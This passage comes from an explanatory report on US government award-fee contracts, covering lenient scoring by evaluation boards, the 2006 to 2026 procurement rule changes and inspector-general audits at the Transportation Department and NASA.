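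Boards also relied on the contractor for much of their information. Gill wrote that program offices had lost staff and tools under earlier reforms, and that the data they received from the contractor's own systems was often overly optimistic. On a long development program, the work consists of drawings and design reviews for years, and many managers learn of major problems only when the contractor has to build something.

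The contractor also presents its own case to the board, and Snyder's industry interviewees said their companies put a lot of effort into this. Nobody has the job of arguing for a lower fee. A monitor who notices a fault can report it but usually has other work, while the company can assign a team to prepare its presentation. Only the contractor has the right to appeal, so a taxpayer cannot challenge a score that seems too generous.

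Contractors' bids gave officials another reason to be generous. All the industry people Snyder interviewed said they counted on part of the award fee when they set their prices and tracked how much each agency or command usually paid. Suppose a company wants a $5 million profit on a job that will cost $100 million, and the contract has a $5 million award-fee pool. If the company expects to score 90, it can include only $500,000 of profit in its price and collect the other $4.5 million as award fee. The government then pays $105 million, the same as it would have without an award fee.

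If the company won with such a bid, a score of 50 would reduce its profit to $3 million. The contracting officers believed that fee-determining officials took contractors' profit into account because they wanted them to stay "healthy". The fee-determining officials said that they did not consider the profit in the original bid and usually did not know it. If the contracting officers were right, high scores encouraged companies to bid low, which then made it harder for officials to give low scores.

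### A model of a lenient evaluator

Economists have studied the same problem among managers who rate their employees. Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel argued in 1993 that supervisors tend to be lenient and to give employees similar ratings. A supervisor who gives a poor rating has to face the employee afterwards, whereas the harm from an inflated rating falls on the company.

A simple model shows how this could affect an award fee. Suppose that a contractor deserves a score of *q*, expects a score of *E* and receives a score of *s*. The official dislikes giving an inaccurate score, and dislikes large errors much more than small ones. Each point below the contractor's expectation also costs the official some trouble, such as meetings, letters and a possible appeal. Overpaying costs the official nothing, because the agency pays the fee. For any score below *E*, the official's total cost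 is:

cost = (a / 2) × (s − q)² + d × (E − s)

Here *a* measures how much the official dislikes inaccuracy, and *d* is the trouble each missing point causes. When the score reaches *E*, the contractor has nothing to complain about and the second term is zero.

When the score *s* is already above the score *q* that the contractor deserves, adding a point adds *a* × (*s* − *q*) to the official's discomfort and saves the official *d* in trouble. The official therefore keeps adding points until the score is *d* / *a* above what the contractor deserves or reaches *E*. A contractor that deserves more than *E* gets the score it deserves.

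If the contractor expects 93 and d / a is 15 points, the scores come out as follows.

| Score deserved | Score given | Fee from a $10 million pool | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | $9.7 million | None |
| 93 | 93 | $9.3 million | None |
| 85 | 93 | $9.3 million | $0.8 million |
| 78 | 93 | $9.3 million | $1.5 million |
| 70 | 85 | $8.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 60 | 75 | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |

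The bunched scores do more harm than the overpayment. Every contractor that deserves a score between 78 and 93 receives 93, so a company that improves from 78 to 93 earns no extra fee, whereas accurate scoring would earn it another $1.5 million. A company that already deserves 93 could let its work slip by 15 points without losing any fee.

If contractors expect the scores they have received before, a new official faces the same expectation of 93 as the last one. Training would not reduce the inflation, since the official in the model already knows exactly what the contractor deserves, but making the official answer for overpayment would. If each extra point of fee caused the official *p* in trouble, such as awkward questions from superiors or auditors, the inflation would fall to (d − p) / a. It would disappear if overpaying caused as much trouble as underpaying.

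The values 93 and 15 are illustrative. The model predicts the clusters of high scores that GAO found, but scores would also cluster high if most contractors did good work.

Bentley MacLeod's 2003 work on subjective evaluation partly supports such bunching. In his model, the employer and the worker each form their own view of the work, and a worker who feels underrated can make trouble for the employer. He showed that the best available contract then has more compressed ratings than it would if both sides could verify performance. By this reasoning, a board that used the whole scale might spend much of its time defending its scores. Some compression is therefore a reasonable way to avoid disputes, but it does not follow that scores should be compressed near the top.

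Disputes became a greater concern for award-fee boards in 1997, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Burnside-Ott v. Dalton* that contracts could not exclude fee decisions from the normal disputes process. Snyder noted that good records are critical if a contractor disputes its fee. A board with thin records would therefore have had another reason to avoid a low score.

Another well-known model, published by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy in 1994, applies less well to government. They asked why workers trust a company that promises them a discretionary bonus, since the company could save money by claiming that the work was poor. They concluded that a company will keep its promise if the future value of the workers' trust is greater than the bonus. An official who sets an award fee keeps none of the money saved and so does not face this temptation. The danger in government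 is therefore overpayment, although an agency that deals with the same few companies for decades also has a relationship to protect.

### How much a score was worth

If scores stay between 85 and 100, only 15 percent of the fee pool depends on performance. The amount at stake, as a share of contract value, is:

effective stake = pool as a share of contract value × range of likely scores

For a pool of 10 percent, the difference between the worst and best likely results is 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 percent of contract value. For a 7 percent pool, the most common size in GAO's defense sample, it is about 1 percent. On the $1 billion contract in the opening example, the difference is $15 million over five years, even though a 10 percent pool looks like a $100 million incentive.

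A typical contractor has even less to gain. If it usually scores 93, a perfect score would earn it another 0.7 percent of contract value, but few contractors could be sure of a perfect score however hard they worked. A major improvement in management that raised the score by three points would earn the contractor another 0.3 percent of contract value, or $300,000 in a half-year with $100 million of work.

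These percentages understate the incentive for a company whose only profit is the award fee. Its profit rises about 18 percent, from $8.5 million at a score of 85 to $10 million at a score of 100, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit would probably notice the difference. Scores also sometimes fell below the range. GAO estimated that contractors received 70 percent or less of the fee in 9 percent of periods, so a badly performing contractor could lose more than 1.5 percent.

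But Snyder's industry interviewees did not seem worried about such losses. They considered it only moderately risky to rely on the fee, because nobody had ever denied them a substantial part of it.

### What officials and contractors thought of the fee

Contracting and program officials told GAO that the incentives had improved performance on an estimated 77 percent of award-fee and incentive-fee contracts. On award-fee contracts, they said the contractor's managers were more attentive and responsive, even on programs that did not get the results officials wanted. They may have been right about the attention, but they had chosen or administered the incentives themselves and could not see how the contractor would have behaved without them.

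All 15 government officials in Snyder's study said that award fees improved performance and were worth the considerable extra work. Most company representatives thought that the fees had some effect, but they saw marked improvement only when the company shared the money with its employees. This makes sense on a maintenance contract, where much of the quality depends on mechanics who may never hear about the board's score. Snyder suggested that officials believed in the incentive mainly because they had been taught in training that it worked.

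Award fees did lead contractors to do work they would not otherwise have done. Most of the industry interviewees said they took on extra tasks to please the board and the fee-determining official. On an ordinary fixed-price contract, they would have claimed more money for some of those tasks. At one base, the Air Force paid award fees to a janitorial company that cleaned on extra days and in buildings its contract did not cover. The government may have gotten useful work cheaply this way, but the companies chose work that evaluators would notice and appreciate, which could differ from what the agency most needed.

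The evaluations could also cost more than the incentive. Maxwell Air Force Base had a $4.6 million contract with an award-fee pool of $40,000 a year. Auditors calculated that administering the contract cost $152,000 a year. If the base paid the whole fee, it would have needed improvements worth $192,000 a year to break even. Administrative costs matter much less on a large weapon program, where the pool can be hundreds of millions of dollars.

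### Evidence from formula fees

Researchers have studied incentive fees for longer than award fees because an incentive-fee formula includes a target cost that they can compare with the actual cost. In *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience* (1968), Fisher concluded that contractors often finished below their target costs because the contracts encouraged them to overstate those targets, not because of the incentives or better cost control. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting* (1968), he added that negotiated targets might be too far from the contractor's real expectations to encourage efficiency. He thought that more competition and better government cost estimates would do more to reduce costs.

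GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987) examined 62 completed fixed-price contracts with incentives for controlling cost. Twenty-seven finished below the target price, 33 above it and two exactly on it. Together they cost $999.4 million, only 0.2 percent above the total target. The contractor's share of each extra dollar ranged from 10 to 50 percent. GAO found no relationship between the size of that share and how far below target a contract finished, though there should have been one if the formula motivated companies to save money.

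In 2005, GAO cited this report among studies showing that incentive fees did not motivate contractors to control costs. The report itself was more favorable, describing the clustering of prices around their targets as a sign that the contracts were working as intended. But the pricing formula produces some of that clustering automatically, because it can keep prices close to their targets even when costs are not. In one of the report's worked examples, a contractor overruns its target cost by 4 percent, but the price rises by only 2.7 percent because the contractor pays a quarter of the overrun. A ceiling also stops the price from rising further, as happened on 13 of the 62 contracts.

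The sample also had an important gap. GAO had looked at 573 contracts, but the other 511 did not yet have a final price or were not available for review. Contracts that finished early may well have had fewer problems.

Cases from the 2005 audit show that an incentive formula could do little about a poor estimate. Officials expected the Navy's incentive-fee contract for LPD 17, an amphibious transport ship, to exceed its $644 million target price by at least 139 percent. On a contract for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 missile, officials reduced costs by $42 million and credited a cost model they had developed on the previous production contract. The incentive may have helped, but knowing what the missile should cost was probably more important.

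More recent claims have the same weakness. William LaPlante, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, told a conference that contracts with incentives had "statistically better" cost and schedule performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now That's Incentive*. But officials tend to choose incentive formulas for work whose cost they can already predict, and that work should go better under any contract. By 2019, fixed-price contracts with incentives made up about half of the Defense Department's spending commitments on major weapon systems. HSToday reports that GAO found the department still had not assessed whether these contracts kept costs and schedules under control.

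Scherer's 1964 book and later research suggested that these results were weak because companies have goals other than profit on the current contract. GAO, summarizing this research, said that the prospect of future government contracts may be a stronger motive. In the opening example, scoring 100 instead of 85 throughout the contract would earn the company an extra $15 million. One more year of the same work, at a score of 93, would bring in $18.6 million in fees and keep the company's engineers employed.

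The Air Force tried to use this motive in 1997, when it introduced the award term, a reward of extra contract time instead of money. The first award-term contract, with McDonnell Douglas for F-15C flight simulators, ran for seven years and could grow to 15 if the service was excellent. By 2001, at least 25 programs had included award terms. The reward was larger, but officials had another reason to be lenient, because extending a contract let the agency put off a new competition. Snyder noted that competitions for service work often took one to two years and enormous effort.

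### The Defense Acquisition University study

The Defense Department responded to the 2005 audit by asking its training school, the Defense Acquisition University, to find out where incentives had worked. *Award and Incentive Fee Contracts* (Tremaine, 2007) presents the results. *Incentive Contracts* (Tremaine, 2007) describes how the study used a standard questionnaire at 25 weapon program offices. The programs included GPS, the C-17 transport plane and SBIRS High, the satellite system GAO had singled out for its overruns.

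The team recommended frequent feedback, so that a contractor's score would never come as a surprise, and measures that the contractor could achieve within an evaluation period. It also favored base fees and experienced, well-trained evaluators. According to Sherman and Lipscomb's later summary, the study found that these practices made a noticeable difference.

The advice is sensible, but the study could not show that award fees worked. The team set out to learn where the fees had made a favorable difference and why, and one of its stated assumptions was that they could be powerful tools. Team members nominated the programs and asked officials in a questionnaire which criteria "drove favorable outcomes", which invited them to describe successes. The team had no comparison group without incentives, and officials in fixed-fee programs might have praised frequent feedback just as much.

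Some of the most useful evidence came from outside the program offices. In June 2006, GAO staff told the team that they had looked for a connection between the fees and good results but found little evidence of one. They also said that the letters fee-determining officials wrote contained little to support the officials' decisions. At a meeting the next month, industry representatives complained that it was hard to connect monthly activities with the goals of a program lasting many years, and that the government did not always apply its criteria as agreed.

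Later research has not settled the matter. Most of it consists of surveys, which record opinions about award fees but cannot measure their effects. In Hearns and Mitchell's survey at a 2007 conference of contract managers, about half of respondents agreed with GAO that the Defense Department's award fees did not motivate contractors to achieve the desired results. Sherman and Lipscomb tried to use actual fee decisions in their Navy study, but the data were hard to get. They selected 13 of 31 contracts and could find fee decisions for only seven.

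### What a fair test would need

In 1987, GAO wrote that only a comparative test could establish whether incentive contracts saved money. The government would have to buy identical items at the same time and under identical conditions, some with a cost incentive and some at a firm fixed price. Nobody had tried this, because two small purchases would presumably cost more than one large one.

A test of award fees would also have to separate the effect of the money from that of the evaluation. An award-fee contractor gets a formal review every six months, and its managers may respond to a critical letter whether or not it affects their profit. An agency could randomly assign similar contracts to three groups. The first would have a fixed fee and ordinary supervision, the second a fixed fee and semiannual reviews, and the third an award fee and the same reviews. Comparing the first two groups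 would show the effect of the reviews, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the money.

People outside the program would have to measure the results, since a board's scores cannot show whether its incentive worked. They would also need to keep the original cost and schedule targets and record changes the government made, so that a new baseline could not hide an overrun.

Weapon programs are poor candidates for testing whether award fees reduce cost growth, because their costs vary so much. Suppose an award fee reduces cost growth by five percentage points, and cost growth has a standard deviation of 30 points. By a common rule of thumb, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about 16 × (30 / 5)², or 576, contracts in each group. GAO drew its 2005 sample from only 597 large defense contracts with award or incentive fees over five years. Detecting a ten-point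 reduction would still take 144 contracts per group.

The fee's effect would have been easier to test in base services. The Air Force had 114 active award-fee contracts at its bases in 1990, many for similar work, and could have measured results such as how many aircraft were ready to fly. Since these results vary less than the cost of developing a new fighter, a test might have needed far fewer contracts.

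An agency could test for lenient scoring without changing any contracts by giving the same evidence to the program's own board and to a board with no connection to the program. Each would score the contractor without seeing the other's result. If the program's board consistently gave higher scores, the difference would be a rough measure of its leniency. Someone other than the contractor would need to select the evidence, because a favourable selection might make both boards equally generous.

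## Rules written in response, 2006 to 2026

Congress and the agencies changed the rules without waiting for such tests. The Defense Department issued new instructions within four months of GAO's 2005 audit, and by October 2009 a government-wide regulation had set a single rating scale and banned rollover, which gave contractors another chance at fees they had failed to earn. The reforms also dealt with what boards scored and how much each rating paid, but agencies could still draw their boards from the offices that ran the programs.

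### The Defense Department's memoranda and the 2007 defense act

James Finley, a deputy under secretary of defense, issued the first memorandum on March 29, 2006, according to The Government Contractor. He told programs to tie award fees as much as possible to "identifiable interim outcomes, discrete events or milestones." His examples were two design reviews completed on time and a successful demonstration of the system. The demonstration is a result, but a contractor can complete a design review on time with a poor design. If a program had no milestone for a year or more, Finley suggested paying part of the fee for progress toward the next one, which would again require a board to judge unfinished work.

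Under the memorandum, satisfactory work was to earn "considerably less" than excellent work, and anything worse was to earn nothing. The Department of Defense justified paying some award fee for satisfactory work on the grounds that base fees were typically limited to 3 percent of target cost, which might not give contractors an adequate profit. But that limit was in the department's own purchasing rules, so the department could have raised it and reserved the award fee for better work, as GAO wanted. The 3 percent cap is still in force in 2026.

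Programs that still wanted to use rollover had to explain in their acquisition strategy why they needed it. Finley put off responding to three of GAO's seven recommendations, including the one on collecting data about fees.

Ken Krieg, then the department's head of acquisition, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2006 that the memorandum was only a first step. Section 814 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007, enacted that October, gave the department 180 days to issue detailed guidance. The department had to define acquisition outcomes in terms of cost, schedule and performance, set the share of fee for each level of performance, and forbid any award fee for work that was below satisfactory or did not meet the contract's basic requirements. It also had to explain when, if ever, programs could use rollover, and develop measures of whether the fees improved results.

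The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the section required an independent evaluation of how fee decisions affected contractors' performance, according to the legislative history collected in Wifcon's *Linking of Award and Incentive Fees to Acquisition Outcomes*. The enacted section instead has a requirement headed "Assessment of Independent Evaluation Mechanisms". A study of possible mechanisms was presumably easier to agree on, but a study of whether the fees worked would have been far more useful.

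The department's second memorandum, of April 24, 2007, supplied the missing percentages, including the limit of 50 percent for satisfactory work. GAO reports that the department also recommended in the memorandum that contracts on which only some results were measurable combine a formula for those results with an award fee for the rest. That way, a program could not use the difficulty of measuring management, for example, as a reason to leave cost to the board's judgment.

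When the department issued the new scale, it also told the military services to start collecting data on award fees. The first data therefore described payments under older plans, so the median of 93 percent that the department calculated for 2007 is not evidence that the scale had failed.

### NASA's rules and the White House guidance

NASA had already tried to fix its award fees with written rules. In the early 1990s, its inspector general found that the agency was paying excessive fees with little emphasis on results, rolling over unearned fee and failing to penalize poor work. NASA responded with new regulations and an award-fee guide, which it revised in 1994, 1997 and 2001. The guide contained much of what GAO later recommended to the Defense Department. But in 2007, GAO found that NASA was not consistently following the guide on its largest contracts.

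The FAR and NASA's own guidance already required the agency to weigh the costs and benefits of using an award fee, but GAO found that NASA had not done the analyses. In June 2007 NASA began requiring contracting officers to document them. A written analysis at least gives an auditor something to look for, although an official who wants to use an award fee can probably find benefits to list. In August 2008 NASA's leadership told staff to use award-fee contracts only in limited circumstances.

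The White House budget office extended the reforms to other agencies on December 4, 2007. In *Appropriate Use of Incentive Contracts*, Paul Denett, who ran the office's procurement policy, asked agencies' chief acquisition officers to review their policies (Denett, 2007). Fees were to depend on "demonstrated results, as opposed to effort", and work below satisfactory was to earn nothing. Agencies were to allow rollover only on a limited basis and with prior approval. Denett also wanted a written cost-benefit analysis approved by someone above the contracting officer.

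Denett sent senior officials a two-page memorandum and a checklist, and asked them to distribute both broadly. GAO's auditors visited the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security for their 2009 report. Many of the officials they met, at various levels, worked on the contracts the guidance was meant to change but did not know about it or what it contained. Staff at all three departments said they needed more guidance on award fees. The senior officials had apparently not passed the memorandum on, or had done so in a way that few people noticed.

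Homeland Security had less excuse than the others, because its appropriations act for fiscal year 2008 separately required it to link award fees to acquisition outcomes. In September 2008 Energy wrote guidance for the contractors that manage its sites. The guidance called for clearly defined objectives and limits on rollover. In May 2009 GAO recommended that all three departments write or update their rules. They agreed, but within five months a regulation had covered most of what those rules would have addressed.

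### The government-wide regulation

Congress had ordered that regulation in section 867 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2009. The section was aimed at agencies other than the Defense Department, which section 814 already covered. It gave the government a year from October 14, 2008, to put similar requirements into the FAR.

The two interagency councils that draft the FAR met the deadline on its last day. Their interim rule, published in the Federal Register (2009), took effect before the public could comment. The rule introduced the government-wide rating scale and required every award-fee plan to use it. Before an agency could sign an award-fee contract, the head of its contracting office had to justify the choice in writing, with an analysis of risks, costs and benefits.

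The councils went further on rollover than Congress had required. Section 867 called for direction on the circumstances, "if any", in which agencies could use it, and the councils banned it altogether. They argued that a second chance to earn the fee weakened the effect of the rating for the original period. They also wrote that agencies used rollover sparingly and less often than before, which suggests that the councils expected little resistance.

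In discussing the effect on small businesses, the councils thought that some evaluators might have given lower ratings in the past because they knew the contractor could try again. If so, the ban on rollover would lead those evaluators to raise their scores. In the earlier example, a contractor that scored 70 ended up with 94 percent of its fee through rollover. A board that considered this fair could now give a score of 94 instead. The government would then save no money and would have no low score on record for the bad half-year.

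The prohibition on paying for unsatisfactory work also has a weakness, because it applies only to the contractor's overall performance. The codified text in *Subpart 16.4* makes this explicit with the words "in the aggregate". Suppose that a contractor scores 90 on technical performance, 70 on schedule and 30 on cost control, and that the plan gives half the weight to technical performance and a quarter each to the others:

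0.50 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 70

If the plan converts points directly into fee, the contractor earns $7 million of a $10 million pool despite very poor cost control. The FAR lets each plan set its own method for reaching a rating, so an agency may deny all fee for a failure on cost but is not required to.

The same rule requires every agency to collect data on the fees it pays and to evaluate regularly whether the fees improve contractors' performance. In 2009 only the Defense Department was collecting such data, and it used the data mainly to answer questions from Congress. The rule sets no common format and does not require agencies to publish the results.

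The rule defines an evaluation board as the team of people named in the award-fee plan and does not require any of them to come from outside the program. The incentives that favored high scores therefore remained, although a board now had to rate ordinary work "very good" to pay 90 percent of the fee for it.

The final rule followed in September 2010. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2005-46; Introduction* (2010), it made only minor changes. Contracting officers could set a base fee above zero but did not have to, although Denett had recommended one. The new requirements applied to new contracts, so a long contract signed before October 2009 could keep its old scale and rollover clause unless the agency changed the terms.

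### Additions by the Defense Department and NASA

Agencies then added their own rules. The Department of Energy turned the FAR's requirements into a checklist for reviewing award-fee plans, and NASA (2011) revised its regulations to match the new text. The Defense Department made a larger change in February 2011 by ending provisional payments, which contractors had received before officials evaluated their work. Its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Contracts* (2011) also addressed a requirement to make 40 percent of the fee pool available for the final evaluation.

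That requirement still applies. The current version is in the *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). A contract with a $100 million pool and ten evaluation periods illustrates the requirement's effect. Suppose the contractor scores 93 in the first nine periods, but the finished product is so poor that the final evaluation is unsatisfactory.

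| Arrangement | Available at the final evaluation | Fee the contractor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pool divided equally | $10 million | $83.7 million |
| 40 percent held for the end | $40 million | $55.8 million |
| NASA's rule for satellites and other end items | The whole pool | Nothing |

Holding back 40 percent of the award fee for the final evaluation makes the final result matter much more than dividing the fee equally among evaluation periods would. This is less severe than NASA's approach, but officials may be more willing to use it because the government does not have to ask for a refund. The head of the contracting activity can approve a smaller percentage.

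NASA kept its own system of provisional payments for end items, and NASA (2016) clarified how to calculate them and how the final evaluation works. The Defense Department received comments from only three respondents on its 2010 proposal, and NASA received only one comment in 2016.

Congress also used award fees to punish particular kinds of misconduct. The defense acts for 2010 and 2011 led to a rule about contractors whose gross negligence or reckless disregard endangers government personnel. If someone dies or is seriously injured, the contracting officer must consider reducing or denying the fee for the period involved and recovering any fee already paid for it. A similar rule covers private security work in military operations. Neither rule requires the officer to impose a penalty.

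### The move away from award fees

The Defense Department was also using award fees less while these rules were being written. GAO compared the department's cost-plus contracts in fiscal years 2005 and 2008.

| Type of fee | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Award fee | 40% | 33% |
| Fixed fee | 36% | 40% |
| Incentive fee | 15% | 19% |
| No fee | 9% | 9% |

Fixed fees gained as much as incentive fees, so about half of the shift was to contracts with a weaker incentive than the award-fee contracts they replaced. The shift still saved the department the work of evaluation and ended payments that looked like rewards for failure. The figures cannot show whether the audits and memoranda caused the shift, since the department may also have been buying different kinds of work.

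Other agencies still relied heavily on award fees when the new FAR rules began to apply to them. In fiscal year 2008, contracts with award fees accounted for about half of cost-plus spending at Energy and Homeland Security, and a little over a third at Health and Human Services.

The Defense Department's rules now push programs further toward formulas by requiring objective criteria wherever possible and forbidding the use of cost-plus-award-fee contracts to avoid setting objective targets. Congress has also limited cost-plus contracts, the type that award fees are usually attached to. The defense act for 2013 bars the department from using cost-reimbursement contracts for the production of major weapons unless an exception applies.

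Recent spending figures do not separate out award fees. A White House review found that agencies committed about $120 billion to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, but that total covers only consulting and combines contracts with every type of fee, so it does not show whether award fees have continued to decline since 2008.

### The 2026 order on fixed prices

President Trump cited that $120 billion when he signed Executive Order 14402 on April 30, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), makes fixed-price contracts the default. A contracting officer who wants to use another type must justify it in writing to the agency head, who must also approve the contract if it exceeds $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security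 or $10 million elsewhere. Each agency had 90 days to review its ten largest contracts that were not fixed-price and try to move them toward fixed prices.

The order's loose definition of a fixed-price contract includes contracts that "tie profit to performance-based metrics when appropriate", which could describe a cost-plus contract with an award fee. But the order also lists cost-reimbursement contracts among those that need a justification.

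The FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, resolved the ambiguity by revising the text to match the order. It published the changes on July 1, 2026, according to *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026). Under the revised text, a cost-plus-award-fee contract above the threshold needs the agency head's approval unless an exception applies. The agency head can delegate the decision only to the chief acquisition officer or another senior official who is not a career civil servant.

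The new text is a "deviation", which agencies adopt in place of the codified regulation until the council completes a formal rulemaking. The GSA, which manages federal buildings and much of the government's common purchasing, has told its staff to follow the new text. The rulemaking will include public comment, so the wording could still change.

#### What survived the rewrite

The *FAR Overhaul* keeps both main prohibitions from 2009. Agencies cannot roll over unearned fee, and a contractor cannot earn any award fee if its cost, schedule and technical performance in the aggregate is below satisfactory. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) marks every change the council made to carry out the order, and only the letters of the paragraphs containing these two bans changed. Agencies must still use the rating table, analyze costs and benefits,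 and collect data on the fees they pay.

#### Fixed prices with award fees

An agency can avoid the new approval requirement by adding an award fee to a fixed price, as long as the fee depends only on factors other than cost. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will use such contracts more often. This seems likely, since they now give contracting officers an easier way to keep some discretion over profit.

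Under such a contract, a board can give a low score without eliminating the company's earnings. But the codified rating table allows up to half of the award fee for satisfactory work. If an agency added a $5 million award-fee pool to the $108 million fixed price in the opening example, a contractor that only met its requirements could receive another $2.5 million for work the price already covers. The agency can set a lower payment, and it has little reason to pay the maximum on a fixed-price contract.

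The exemption from the approval applies only if the award fee does not depend on cost, but the general rules for award fees require the amount to reflect cost, schedule and technical performance. The two rules may be compatible on a firm-fixed-price contract, where the contractor's costs do not change the price to the government and a board has little to judge on cost. The text contains no guidance on how a board should apply both.

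#### Research and development

Research and development contracts and the development of major systems before production are exempt from the approval. The four defense programs that made the 2005 audit notorious were all in development and would probably have been exempt. The new requirement therefore applies mainly to services and other routine work, where fixed prices are easier to set, and does little about the kind of program that had both the largest fees and the largest overruns.

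The order and the FAR Council's regulatory text differ slightly on research and development. The order exempts it from the agency head's approval, but not from the written justification that goes to the agency head. The regulatory text exempts it from both. The contracting officer must still explain the choice of contract in the acquisition plan or the contract file, and the head of the contracting activity must still find that an award fee is in the government's interest. The rollover ban and the rating table also still apply to research contracts with award fees.

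The 2026 approval requirement applies to some contracts already signed, whereas the 2009 rule covered only new ones. The agency should approve a justification by July 15, 2027, for any contract above the threshold that had at least 18 months left on July 15, 2026, including any optional extensions, unless an exception applies. An agency head who approves the justification can leave the award-fee plan unchanged.

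## What audits found after the rules changed

After 2009, inspectors general, who audit their own agencies, took over much of the checking from GAO. At Transportation, NASA and Defense, they mainly checked whether the files justified the fees. Their first reports came out after the new rules but covered many older contracts, so they show more about the old practices than about the effect of the rules.

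### Unexplained ratings at the Transportation Department

*Improvements in Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Processes* (2010), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reviewed 24 contracts, 21 of them picked at random. In the rating periods it checked, the department had paid $15.1 million of the $16.5 million available in award fees, or 91 percent.

The auditors then checked the monitors' reports for the reasons behind the ratings. Of the 22 contracts with a completed rating period, only two had enough documentation. Three had no ratings, and 17 had ratings without adequate reasons. About $14 million of the fees, or 92 percent by the auditors' count, depended on the ratings for those 17 contracts.

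One monitor rated a contractor's timeliness "excellent" and gave as the reason "There were no schedule issues." On the same contract, the auditors asked eight monitors how they applied the ratings and got eight different answers. One thought "excellent" work could contain one error per task, and another would allow three. On half the contracts, the same people filled more than one role. On two of them, the chair of the evaluation board was also a monitor and so reviewed his or her own ratings.

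The auditors estimated from a random sample that the department had paid $140.6 million without proper justification by the end of 2007. The margin of error was 46.3 percent, which gives a range of about $75 million to $206 million. The upper end is impossible if the auditors were right that the 41 contracts they sampled from had only about $171 million of award fee available. The share of poorly documented ratings is therefore more useful than the dollar estimate.

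The department rejected both figures. It said the auditors had overlooked the rating panels' reports, which ran to 15 or 20 pages per period on one contract. The auditors replied that they had focused on the monitors because the monitors observed the work. That choice was reasonable, but a fee with no written justification may still have been deserved.

The department also argued that award fees had saved it $1.4 million compared with fixed fees. That amount is the part of the award-fee pool that contractors failed to earn, and it counts as a saving only if a fixed fee would have equaled the whole pool. A contractor that expects to collect 91 percent of a pool would presumably accept a fixed fee of about that size, which would eliminate the saving.

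The Defense Department's inspector general reached a similar result in late 2010 in an audit of one Navy unmanned aircraft program. The audit found that officials had not justified $4.1 million in fees or the use of about $1 million in rollover. The program's staff did not know the criteria for award-fee contracts, and the auditors considered most of the Navy's replies inadequate.

### What NASA disputed in 2013

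NASA OIG's *NASA's Use of Award-Fee Contracts* (2013) had a larger sample, 45 contracts drawn at random from 186. The auditors examined 502 evaluation periods, many from before the 2009 rules, and reported $69.7 million in incorrect payments and questioned costs.

About $66.4 million of that, or 95 percent, was money that NASA had paid too early. On 26 of the 45 contracts, contracting officers had exceeded NASA's limits on payments before a final evaluation. The formulas were so confusing that an official at headquarters made a mistake explaining them to the auditors. NASA objected that the figure gave the impression of $66.4 million in overpayments, and the auditors acknowledged that the agency could still correct the payments. Paying early weakens the agency's position if the work goes badly, but it does not by itself raise the final fee.

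The remaining $3.2 million concerned the fees themselves. The largest item was about $1 million on a contract with Aerojet for a weather-satellite instrument. NASA's rules required a separate criterion for cost control, with at least a quarter of the weight. The award-fee plan had none, so the auditors declared a quarter of the fee unsupported. NASA answered that this ignored how well the contractor had controlled costs. The objection seems right, because although the plan was defective, nobody knew what score a proper plan would have produced.

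#### When a contractor has earned its fee

The most important disagreement was over whether NASA's final evaluations of hardware, which reopen the whole fee pool, amounted to rollover. NASA argued that a contractor on a hardware contract earns nothing until the final evaluation, so there is no unearned fee to roll over. The inspector general thought this argument put form over substance, and pointed out that NASA's own contracts and letters described the interim fees as "earned".

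Aerojet's interim scores on its contract averaged 84 percent, with serious complaints about cost growth, management and delays. In one period it scored 52 and received no fee. After the instrument had worked flawlessly in orbit for several months, NASA gave Aerojet a final score of 95 percent and applied it to the whole $6.5 million fee pool. Aerojet received $835,470 more than it had earned under its interim scores.

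NASA had a good argument on technical quality, because an instrument in orbit provides better evidence than a review of unfinished work. But the board also raised the contractor's program management score from 40 in the worst period to 96, and its schedule score from 64 to 94, crediting a new management team with turning the project around. A working instrument shows that the contractor solved its problems, but the delivery was still late and the project still cost more. A final evaluation could reassess quality without changing the schedule score.

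The auditors found that only one of 22 hardware contracts had specific criteria for the final evaluation, which alone determined the total fee. NASA rejected the auditors' advice to add such criteria, saying that existing rules already required it to tell contractors how it would assess them. But the evidence that final evaluations raise fees is limited. Only three of the sampled contracts had reached that stage, and the auditors questioned the final payment on one of them.

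NASA had also given contractors second chances by merging evaluation periods. Aerojet was heading for a second consecutive score too low to earn a fee, so officials combined that period with the next one and gave the contractor 86.5 percent for both. They did the same for Orbital Sciences, which was having trouble with a computer on a research satellite, and paid it 62 percent for the combined period. The auditors calculated that the two mergers cost NASA about $677,000. A ban on rollover does not stop this, because the agency can say it has not yet evaluated the first period.

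#### Seven million dollars of evaluations

The inspector general also reported that NASA had spent $7.4 million on evaluations of doubtful use. NASA had once estimated that a single evaluation took the time of five monitors, six board members, a recorder and a contracting officer. The auditors put the cost of this work at about $50,000 in 2013 dollars. They multiplied that by 143 evaluation periods for which contracting officers had not properly recorded whether the fee had motivated the contractor. This accounted for about $7.2 million of the total. The rest was for contracts with undefined objectives or no analysis to justify an award fee.

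NASA objected to the larger sum, and the auditors replied that they had never classed it as a questioned cost. Those reviews had also set the fees and given contractors feedback, so they had some value even when the database entry was poor. Asked in one entry whether the fee had improved performance, a contracting officer wrote that the contractor was "actively pursuing high numerical scores". Only a third of the sampled periods that belonged in the database had been entered.

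NASA fully or partly accepted five of the 12 recommendations and rejected seven.

### The Space Launch System

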